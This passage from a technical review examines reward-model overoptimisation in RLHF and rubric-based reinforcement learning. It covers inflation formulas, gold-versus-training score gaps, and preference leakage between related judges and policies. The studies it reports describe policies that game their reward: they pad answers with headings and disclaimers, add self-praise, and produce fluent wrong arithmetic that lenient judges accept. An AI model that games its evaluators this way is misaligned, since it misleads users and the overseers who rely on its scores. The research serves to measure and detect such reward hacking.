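Suppose a Qwen judge adds a fixed premium of 0.3 points to anything a Qwen policy writes. A Qwen policy with a true gain of 1.0 then goes from 0.3 to 1.3, while a Llama policy with a true gain of 1.2 goes from 0 to 1.2. The Qwen policy has the higher final score, but subtracting each policy's starting score recovers the true gains.

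A growing premium starts near zero and increases as the policy learns to exploit shared errors, so subtracting the starting score removes almost none of it. In the best-of-n example with r = 0.6, it is 0.75 points at n = 16 and 0.99 at n = 64. Afrin and Shihab make a related distinction for the best of K candidates. They show that the expected overstatement is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the judges' average offset for the prompt, which is the same for every candidate and so cannot change which one wins. The second is √(2v log K), where v measures the spread of the error that remains after averaging the judges. This term grows without limit, but slowly, increasing by a factor of about 1.4 from 16 candidates to 256. The bound assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a Gaussian.

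| Comparison of average scores | Fixed family premium | Growing premium |
|---|---|---|
| One policy before and after training | Cancels | Overstates the gain |
| Two checkpoints from one run | Cancels | Usually favours the later one |
| Two policies with the same starting model | Cancels | Can reverse the ranking if they exploited errors unequally |
| Final scores of policies from two families | Favours the related family | Can reverse the ranking if they exploited errors unequally |
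| Gains of policies from two families, each over its own start | Cancels | Can reverse the ranking if they exploited errors unequally |

Subtraction works less well for win rates. If an evaluator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a fixed premium of 0.3 points raises a win rate of 50 percent to 57 percent, but a win rate of 90 percent to only 92 percent. Subtracting the starting win rate therefore understates the policy's improvement. Converting win rates to log-odds before subtracting avoids this.

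A family premium may also change during training. If a judge favours Qwen responses for their style, and training changes that style, the premium could shrink or grow. A team that scores the starting policies learns how large the premium was before training, but not whether training changed it.

### Where the model breaks down

The Gaussian model describes average true gains surprisingly well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as gold and trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its preferences. They derived a formula by treating responses as independent Gaussian draws that a policy chooses among using limited comparison data. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the gold gains. This result doesn't test the inflation formula, which also needs the errors of a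 second evaluator.

The model assumes that one extra point of quality adds one point to both scores. Teams often rescale an evaluator's scores to have a standard deviation of 1, which changes this ratio. In the best-of-16 example, an evaluator with independent errors would then measure the true gain of 1.25 as 0.88. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that in the Gaussian model, best-of-n achieves a fraction of the largest possible gain equal to the correlation between score and quality for the same prompt. In the best-of-16 example, this is 1.25 out of 1.766, or 71 percent. A real judge with a correlation of 0.27 achieved 21 percent, less than the 27 percent the model predicts. Real judges tend to give round numbers, and Landesberg attributes part of the shortfall to these coarse scores, which gave a tie rate of 67 percent.

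The shape of the error distribution matters more as selection becomes stronger. A very high score is good evidence of high quality when errors are Gaussian, but it is more likely to come from a freak error when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common. Gui and colleagues prove that when quality has an upper limit and errors are independent of quality, the quality of the best-of-n response approaches that limit as n grows if errors are Gaussian. It levels off below the limit with Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, and eventually returns to the average of an unselected response with heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach a similar conclusion. They find that Gaussian errors do little harm, but if the error has a heavier power-law tail than the goal, score and goal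 become negatively correlated among the highest scores.

If the reward model's errors were heavy-tailed, shared errors would inflate the measured gain far more than the formula predicts. As optimization continued, the true gain would shrink towards zero while the exploited error kept growing. An evaluator that shared even a tenth of that error would eventually measure a large gain for a policy no better than the initial one.

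Current reward models probably don't often behave this way on ordinary responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found that Starling 7B, an open reward model, gave approximately normally distributed scores to responses from a Llama chat model. Gui and colleagues examined public sets of 32 responses per prompt, covering five tasks and several learned reward models, and found few cases where the highest-scoring responses were worse than average, all in code generation. But in both studies the responses came from policies that had not been optimised against the reward model being tested. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than choosing among 32 samples does.

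Kwa and colleagues suspect that gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because errors depend on quality instead. In their example, quality is standard Gaussian and the reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but responses with a quality between −1 and 1 get a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the reward model looks unbiased. Yet a score above 5 almost certainly belongs to a middling response, because a true quality above 5 is far rarer than an error of that size. The result is worse still if errors vary most among poor responses. Gui and colleagues simulated this case, and in the run with the largest decline, best-of-n did worse than random choice. Quality declined even in a run where the simulated reward model's ranking accuracy was 83 percent.

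Simple linear dependence is easier to handle. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the Gaussian model to errors that covary with quality. Their result changes the true gain from the first formula to

true gain = G · (var(q) + cov(q, t)) / (var(q) + var(t) + 2 · cov(q, t))

Adding an evaluator in the same way gives

measured gain / true gain = 1 + (cov(q, e) + cov(t, e)) / (var(q) + cov(q, t))

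With variances of 1 and r = 0.6, the original formula gives a ratio of measured to true gain of 1.60. The ratio falls to 1.43 if both models underrate the best responses and overrate the worst (covariances of −0.3 with quality), and rises to 1.69 if they exaggerate the differences (covariances of +0.3). Moderate dependence of this kind therefore doesn't change the ratio much, but dependence can have a large effect when errors have heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors tend to accompany low quality, and selection drives quality to its minimum. In their case, quality falls faster when the tails are lighter, which is the reverse of what happens when errors are independent of quality.

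A reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to which case applies. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from one Llama 3 model, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each, and used each in turn as the gold model for the others. They ran best-of-n against reward models of similar accuracy. Gold scores showed almost no decline with one gold model, as the regressional model predicts, but fell noticeably for nearly every reward model with another, whose training data had 15 percent of labels flipped.

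## How far training reward departs from an outside evaluator

Teams can rarely observe the size of the errors in the inflation formula, but they can measure the combined effect of those errors. They train a policy against one reward model or judge, then score it with another that did not supply the reward. For this second score, researchers have used gold models that labelled the training data, judges from other companies and, for arithmetic problems, an answer key. In most of these experiments, the training reward kept rising. The outside score often rose with it for a while, then stalled or fell.

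### Gold scores that rise and then fall

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements, using a 6-billion-parameter gold model that had labelled the data for their smaller training reward models. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The gold score turned out to follow a simple curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting policy scores zero, the gold score R is

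R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficient a controls how quickly the gold score rises at first, and b controls how strongly overoptimisation then lowers it. Both depend on the reward model and differ between methods.

The slope of the best-of-n curve is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or the best of about 147 responses. The gold score there is 1, or one standard deviation of the gold model's scores. At n = 60,000, the largest value in the experiments, the score falls to 0.66, and it doesn't return to zero until n reaches about 24 million. In this example, a team that used n = 60,000 would lose about a third of the peak gain but still score well above its starting point.

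For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and the location of the peak is very sensitive to the coefficients. The peak is at a KL of 55 if a/b is 3 and at 403 if a/b is 4, so a team would struggle to use this formula to decide in advance when to stop training. The formula also fails close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinite slope. The best-of-n formula has stronger support, because Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

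Larger reward models were more robust to optimization. In the reinforcement learning runs, the coefficient a stayed almost constant as the reward model grew, while b shrank. Policies trained against a small and a large reward model should therefore improve at similar rates at first and diverge later, so a comparison that stops early could miss the difference. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but the gap between its training and gold scores was almost the same.

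In these runs, a KL penalty raised the training score that a policy reached at a given KL but left the gold score at that KL unchanged, which widened the gap between the two scores. Someone who saw only the training reward would have concluded that the penalty made training more efficient. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty's effect may depend on their training settings.

Gao et al. found a formula that predicts the gold score at a given KL, but they could not find an equally good one for the training score, so their work does not predict the gap between the two. They also warn that results from their synthetic set-up may not transfer to real settings, for instance because reward models correlate substantially with one another. Their gold and training reward models all used the GPT-3 architecture. If these models share errors that people do not make, the gap between training reward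 and human judgement would be larger than the gap they measured.

### Collecting new labels as the policy changes

Developers often run RLHF in rounds, each time collecting preferences on the latest policy's responses, training a new reward model and optimising again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that if a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, and the coefficients stay the same, its final gold score will be b·d·log k higher than if it had covered d in one round. Using two rounds instead of one adds 0.69bd, a third adds another 0.41bd and a fourth another 0.29bd.

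Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, which labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions in each round. The training reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

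In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. When the team pooled labels from all rounds and restarted the policy from the same initial model each time, the gap between training and gold scores narrowed with every round. For most methods, the gains flattened after the third round, and slight overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

More and better-targeted training data is a simpler explanation for the flattening than the predicted log k. The curve resembles log k, but the formula doesn't really apply because a policy that restarts each round does not accumulate distance. By the fourth round, the reward model had trained on four times as many pairs, including responses from policies that had exploited earlier reward models. Fresh responses seem to matter as well as quantity, since a reward model trained only on the latest round's labels also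 avoided the first round's collapse.

Starting each round from the previous round's policy worked badly. Once such a policy had overoptimised, better reward models did not correct this, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Average scores also did not show the whole problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of training and gold scores, the two diverged again at high KL in every round.

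A narrowing gap between the training reward and the outside evaluator's scores shows that the reward model is learning to score as its labeler does, mistakes included. If the same LLM judge labels every round and scores the final policy, a small gap is weak evidence that the policy is good.

### Accurate judges that train worse policies

In story-writing experiments, Raychev and colleagues tested whether a training judge that agrees more with the gold judge also trains a better policy. They trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the gold judge's labels for about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories. Some judges answered immediately and others reasoned first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the non-reasoning judges did on held-out human stories.

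In seven of eight matched settings, however, the policy trained by the judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak Elo rating from the gold judge than the policy trained by the reasoning judge. The average difference was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67 percent of comparisons on the usual chess scale. Further training could also make a reasoning judge more accurate but worse at training policies. A 4-billion-parameter judge with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3 percent accuracy.

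The training judge's ratings and the gold ratings have no common scale, so the fall from a policy's peak gold rating to its final one is a better guide to overoptimisation than the gap between training and gold ratings. This fall averaged 60 points for judges that answered immediately and 130 for judges that reasoned first. Such falls can change which policy rates higher. One policy trained by a tuned reasoning judge peaked at 803 and ended at 501, below the 542 of a policy trained by the untuned version of the same judge.

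A policy can also fall short because it was optimised too little. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the peak gold rating rose from 357 under the strongest penalty to 1,122 under the weakest. In that range, the extra freedom improved the policy far more than it damaged it, at least as measured by the gold judge.

The gold judge also answers immediately and comes from the same model family as the other models in the experiment. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore share preferences with the judges that answer immediately. Their follow-up of 80 comparisons, which used another Qwen3 judge, is consistent with this concern. In the two settings it covered, the gold ratings imply win rates of roughly 69 and 82 percent for the policies trained by judges that answered immediately. The second judge preferred those policies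 in 17 of 40 comparisons (43 percent) and 25 of 40 (63 percent). The figures might still be compatible given so few comparisons, and the second judge used a different rubric, but the follow-up does not support an advantage as large as the gold judge found.

### Rubric training scored by a panel

None of the gold models discussed so far was independent of the training labels. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used independent evaluators in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific questions, each with its own rubric. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave the reward in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the policy's answers on the same rubrics.

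Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92 percent in each field. To track these disagreements during training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart. They calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected.

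With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. In medicine with the weak judge, the share rose by about 25 points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. Part of any such rise may come from genuine improvements running out, since that alone would make false credits a larger share of new credits.

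The panel includes one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, and OpenAI also made both training judges. This overlap probably doesn't inflate the measured share of falsely credited criteria, because a criterion counts as falsely credited only if all three panel members reject it. If GPT-5.4 has the same leniency as a training judge, the measured share goes down.

Training against the weak judge still improved the policy somewhat. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.246 to 0.379 and then slipped to 0.360. In science, it rose from 0.302 to 0.357 and ended at 0.353. The weak judge's own score showed no sign of a peak and was still near its maximum at the end of training. The policy's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, also rose and then fell. It went from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then dropped to 0.277 by step 450,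 losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 on HealthBench and finished at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted more than 53,000 false credits by cause. In about a third, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion. In another third, it credited something the answer only implied. Most of the rest were loose matches, such as an answer on the right topic without the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Two judges of different quality may therefore be lenient in similar ways, and a somewhat better judge won't necessarily catch everything a policy has learned from a worse one.

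### Removing the rubric from the evaluation

In the strong judge's medicine run, the reward closely tracked the panel's score, and the HealthBench gain lasted. But the training judge and the panel both graded against the same kind of rubric, so Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare the trained policy with the starting one, with and without the rubric. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4 percent when they didn't.

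The ratings without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Starting policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics offer a plausible explanation. About 90 percent of their weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while less than 9 percent depends on avoiding errors or other faults. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The share of criteria they met for containing something rose from 28 to 43 percent, while the share they met for avoiding faults fell slightly, from 52 to 50 percent.

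The instructions for the second comparison may have exaggerated the loss by biasing the judges against long answers. The judges had to count false claims and score an answer that listed many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but a judge with different instructions might have put the overall loss at less than a full point. On HealthBench prompts, where the trained policy's answers lengthened less, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

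Even so, the same three models reversed their preference when the rubric was removed. Switching to another company's evaluator while keeping the rubric would not have revealed this.

### Two judges, and why the size of the gap is ambiguous

In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini gave the training reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy's answers on held-out prompts and rubrics. The main policy was Qwen3-8B, again with separate runs for medicine and science.

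In medicine, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers kept rising to 72 percent. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the gold score peaked at 67.5 percent and had fallen almost 22 points by step 600.

Yang and colleagues say they interpret only how the two curves move apart, never the size of the gap. If Claude were stricter and always credited 25 points less than GPT-4o-mini, the gap would be 25 points for every policy, including one that had exploited nothing. A single measurement of 44 points therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from strictness and how much from exploited errors. But a fixed difference in strictness shifts a whole curve by the same amount, so it can't make one curve fall while the other rises.

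A widening gap between the reward model's score and the outside evaluator's score is weaker evidence of exploitation than the two scores moving in opposite directions. Suppose quality improves and the outside evaluator's score rises by 10 points, while the reward model's score rises by 20 because its scale is stretched. The gap widens by 10 points even though the policy has exploited nothing. A fixed stretch like this would not turn a rise into a fall.

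The test can still fail if the gold judge's errors change with the policy. If Claude penalizes headings more than readers would, and the policy learns to add them, the gold score could fall while real quality stayed the same. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and examined the answers directly. Late in training, the policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science every answer hit the length limit. That makes a real decline in quality much more likely than an error by the gold judge.

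The same experiments show that training reward can be a poor guide to which of two policies is better. Rubric dropout, the method the paper is named after, removes a random part of each rubric at every training step so that the policy cannot rely on any one criterion. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for the 8-billion-parameter policy, with and without dropping about half the criteria.

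| Run | Training reward | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 98.0 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, half dropped | 97.6 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 94.8 | 50.4 |
| Science, half dropped | 95.7 | 57.4 |

In medicine, the training reward is slightly higher for the policy with the lower gold score. In science, the same policy leads on both measures, but by less than one point in training reward and by seven in gold score. The comparison also depends on the checkpoint. The two medical policies scored 31.2 and 31.5 at their best checkpoints, so most of the benefit of dropout comes from a slower decline afterwards.

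Nearly all of these results come from single runs. The exception is a smaller medical policy, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with the same dropout settings. The two runs had average gold scores of 23.1 and 26.2. This three-point difference is larger than the two-point gain from dropout in the medical table, so that gain could be luck, though the seven-point gain in science is harder to explain that way.

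Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem of an uncertain gold judge by adding a bonus to the judge's score during training whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They therefore knew exactly how much of the reward was unearned. The Qwen3-4B policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. On HealthBench, a policy rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without the bonus and 42.8 before training.

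Some outside evaluators did not detect the damage. Among policies trained to follow instructions, the self-praising one scored 23.7 on a test of that skill, far below the clean one's 33.3. On Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark with an LLM judge, it scored higher than the clean one, 10.5 against 8.5. The team suspects that this judge gives higher scores for some of the same habits. Their own clean score is also limited. It would not reveal any bias the Qwen model already had, because the same model produces that score and detects the planted feature.

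### Arithmetic with an answer key

When problems have exact answers, the outside evaluation doesn't depend on the evaluator's taste. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. The reward was a judge's confidence that the policy's solution was right, based on the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The judges came from several model families and stayed frozen throughout. Wang then checked the policies against the answer key on 200 held-out problems.

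Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, the largest average gain in accuracy at any checkpoint was 3.7 percentage points. Even that figure is probably flattering, because it is the best of at least 20 evaluations, each with a standard error of more than three points. Meanwhile, the judge accepted more of the policy's answers in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded acceptance. The results for the smaller policy after 150 steps show how far the two measures can separate:

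| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Answer key | Not applicable | 33% → 32% |

Most of the accepted wrong solutions were fluent but had an error in the set-up or the arithmetic. In one that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the policy worked out correctly that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41.

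The last row of the table is a control, in which Wang used the answer key as the reward. It shows how much the training method could have improved the policies with a perfect judge. On a larger set of 500 problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points from this training (95 percent interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges account for at least part of that policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (interval −1.5 to 5.9), which is compatible with no gain. Its flat accuracy under the best judge is therefore weak evidence about that judge's quality. Its collapse to 2 or 9 percent under the weakest judges is stronger evidence, because its accuracy did not collapse when the answer key was the reward.

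Gao and colleagues' gold scores rose at first, but accuracy here showed no clear initial rise. Before training began, the judges already accepted between 16 and 56 percent of wrong answers, so the policy could exploit their errors from the first step. The judges that best distinguished right answers from wrong ones at the start generally accepted fewer wrong answers by the end.

Even accuracy measured against an answer key can mislead if the team changes how it samples answers. When the policies answered training problems with random sampling, their accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, in one case from 51 to 74 percent. Wang tested that policy on the held-out problems after 50 steps. Its accuracy had risen by 23 points with random sampling, but by only 3.5 points when it always chose its most likely next word, and the smaller gain could be chance. Training had mainly made the policy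 more consistent in giving the answers it already favoured, which helps someone who uses random sampling but is different from solving new problems.

These judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning, the largest had 8 billion parameters, and training used no KL penalty. Stronger judges and a KL penalty would probably narrow the gap.

### The sizes side by side

The table collects the main results. "Link to training" means anything the evaluator shares with, or supplied to, the process that produced the reward.

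| Study | Evaluator's link to training | What the number measures | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Labelled the training pairs | Gold score at each KL | A curve that rises, then falls |
| Wolf and colleagues | Labelled the pairs in every round | KL beyond which the first-round gold score is negative | About 200 |
| Raychev and colleagues | Labelled the training pairs, same model family | Average fall in gold Elo from peak to final checkpoint | 60 (immediate answer), 130 (reasoning first) |
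| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak judge | Same rubrics, one of three panel members from the same company | Share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects | 39% → 65% (medicine), 63% → 75% (science) |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, strong judge | No rubric, same panel | Change in overall rating on a 7-point scale, medicine | −1.02 |
| Yang and colleagues, full rubric | Different company, new prompts and rubrics | Fall in gold score from its peak to step 600, science | Almost 22 points |
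| Wang | None (answer key) | Largest average accuracy gain in 12 settings | 3.7 points |

Averaging these rows would be meaningless because Elo points, percentages of criteria and points on a 7-point scale can't be converted into one another. The rows also measure different changes. Some measure a fall from the best checkpoint, which a team could avoid by stopping training earlier. Wang's row measures the largest gain, and Mahmoud and colleagues' rating compares the trained policy with the starting one. The amount of training also differs, and it strongly affects the gap.

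Readers also cannot rank the evaluators by the size of the gap each one found. A small gap can mean that the policy did little to exploit the training judge's errors, or that the evaluator shares those errors and did not detect the exploitation. To separate these explanations, a team would have to score the same policies with evaluators related to the training judge and with unrelated ones.

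## How much the score rises when the evaluator is related to the training signal

Few experiments score the same responses with both related and unrelated evaluators, and those that do vary different relations. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) varied the link between the reward model and the evaluator, which bears most directly on circular measurement. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) varied the link between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) the link between the policy and the reward model. The effects differ in size and kind, so a reassuring result for one relation is weak evidence about the others.

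### Reward models that share a pretraining run

Eisenstein and colleagues built reward models that differed in one respect at a time. They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in the random seed, which changed the initial weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same preference data, again changing only the seed. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and size.

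Two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue, used human preferences. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. The largest summarisation reward models matched human preferences on 71.4 percent of pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so accuracy would not have been a reason to prefer one over another.

The differences appeared when Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to pick the best of n responses. They then scored the winners with that model, with other models from the same pretraining run, and with models from different pretraining runs. The table shows how much higher each kind of evaluator scored the winners than a randomly drawn response.

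| Task and size of reward model | Same reward model | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (n = 64), 220 million | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| Summaries (n = 64), 770 million | 2.12 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| Summaries (n = 64), 3 billion | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |
| Dialogue (n = 32), 220 million | 1.61 | 1.48 | 1.25 |
| Dialogue (n = 32), 770 million | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.24 |
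| Dialogue (n = 32), 3 billion | 1.71 | 1.51 | 1.38 |

The measured gain was 10 to 25 percent larger with evaluators from the same pretraining run as the reward model that made the selection than with evaluators from other runs. It was 24 to 36 percent larger when that reward model was itself the evaluator. For dialogue, the same-run excess shrank from 18 to 10 percent as the models grew, but for summaries it showed no clear trend.

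The excess behaves much as the Gaussian formula predicts. For the largest summary models, it was 18 percent at n = 2 and 17 percent at n = 64, but in absolute terms it grew from 0.09 to 0.28 points.

These percentages probably understate the problem, because reward models from other runs are not independent. They share the preference data, the architecture and the kind of text used in pretraining. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy against the average of five reward models from different runs, about half of its dialogue replies became lists, compared with roughly 8 percent of the replies in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The individual reward models rewarded the same changes, so an evaluator from another pretraining run would probably have scored them highly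 too.

Splitting the preference data between the training reward model and the evaluator does not make them fully independent. Eisenstein and colleagues point to a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, which trained each model on one half of the data. The two models' scores diverged during policy training, but both models had been pretrained on the same data, so the true gap may have been wider.

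To examine the effect of shared preference data, Eisenstein and colleagues compared a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preference data as the training reward models, with PaLM 2, a Google model that was not trained on those data and was prompted to pick the better response. The policies showed more overoptimisation when PaLM 2 was the evaluator, with win rates that fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. This suggests that the T5 evaluator shared errors with the training reward models through the data, but the two evaluators also differ in pretraining, size and scoring method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data.

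Later evidence on this relation is less direct. Christian and colleagues' finding that reward models inherit values from their base fits the T5 results, but the correlations that Wang and colleagues report suggest that a shared base matters little. Their gold score averages two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one built on Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.1. If a shared base mattered much, a small Qwen reward model should agree more with the Qwen gold model than with the Llama one. But for every small reward model, the correlations with the two gold models differed by at most 0.03. This test is weak because all the scores track quality, which is the main reason they correlate. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models also looked alike until one of them selected the responses.

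### Judges that supplied the training data

LLM judges tend to favour their own outputs, which is known as self-preference or egocentric bias. This seems to be partly due to familiarity, because judges give higher marks to text they find predictable. Preference leakage, the subject of Li and colleagues' paper, is a less visible form of the problem in which the judge favours a different model that learned from the outputs of the judge or a related model.

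Li and colleagues gave the same 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They then compared the fine-tuned models in pairs on two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, using GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama as judges.

To measure the bias, let WR(i, j) be the win rate of source i's student when model j is the judge. The preference leakage score for a pair of sources is

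PLS(i, j) = ½ · [(WR(i, i) − A_i) / A_i + (WR(j, j) − A_j) / A_j]

where A_i is the average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j), and A_j is the average of WR(j, j) and WR(j, i). Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60 percent of the time with GPT-4o as judge but only 40 percent of the time with Gemini. Each judge then puts its own student 10 points above an average of 50, and the score is 20 percent. For evenly matched students, the score equals the difference between the two judges' win rates in percentage points.

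With Mistral students, the score was 23.6 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 percent for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1 percent for GPT-4o and Llama. The score only measures how far two judges disagree in favour of their own students, because one student's win is the other's loss. If GPT-4o and Llama both favour the same style, the score will not detect it, so a score near zero does not prove that neither judge is biased. When two judges disagree, the score also cannot show which one is wrong.

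Li and colleagues then varied the relation between data source and judge, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation between data source and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Source learned from the judge's answers, same instructions | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Source learned from the judge's answers, different instructions | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
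| Same family and series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inherited cases, a Mistral model learned from GPT-4o or Gemini and then wrote the training data for a new Mistral student. Two rounds of fine-tuning passed on the judge's preferences almost undiminished. Researchers could truthfully say that an open Mistral model wrote their training data, and a GPT-4o judge might still favour the resulting model.

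The last two rows show that "same family" covers both close and more distant relations between models. In the same-series case, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the different-series case, the judges were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues attribute the lower score to differences in architecture and training data. The older judges were also weaker, and a judge that often guesses pulls win rates towards 50 percent, which lowers the score whether or not the judge is biased. With 500 and 805 test questions, an average of 2.8 percent could also be due to chance.

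The leakage score also depends heavily on how the student learns. In RLHF, a related model often supplies only preference labels, not answers to copy. To imitate this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on human-written answers, sampled two responses to each prompt, asked the source models which was better and trained on those choices with DPO. The score fell from 23.6 percent with copied answers to 5.2 percent. This suggests that training on a judge's answers transmits its preferences more strongly than training on its labels, at least over a short training run. It doesn't show how much the score would rise if a reward model were trained on those labels and a policy were then optimized against it for hundreds of reinforcement learning steps.

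Judges can favour their students without recognising them. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' responses, the judges did about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained for the task could tell three students apart 82.4 percent of the time, so the responses did differ in detectable ways. In a later run with Gemini 2.0 as a judge, rewriting responses to neutralise their style cut the GPT and Gemini score from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, and neutralising the format cut it to 9.8 percent. The bias was smallest on mathematics questions and larger on writing and programming, where judgements are more subjective.

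Another test used human preferences to identify the judge's mistakes. GPT-4 judged pairs of responses in which one came from a student model trained on GPT outputs, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. Li and colleagues computed how often GPT-4 chose the student's response when people preferred the other, then subtracted how often it made the opposite mistake. The difference was 17.8 points. GPT-4's relation to the students may not explain all of this difference, because an unrelated judge might also favor them if, for example, they write fluent but shallow answers.

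### Policies and reward models from the same family

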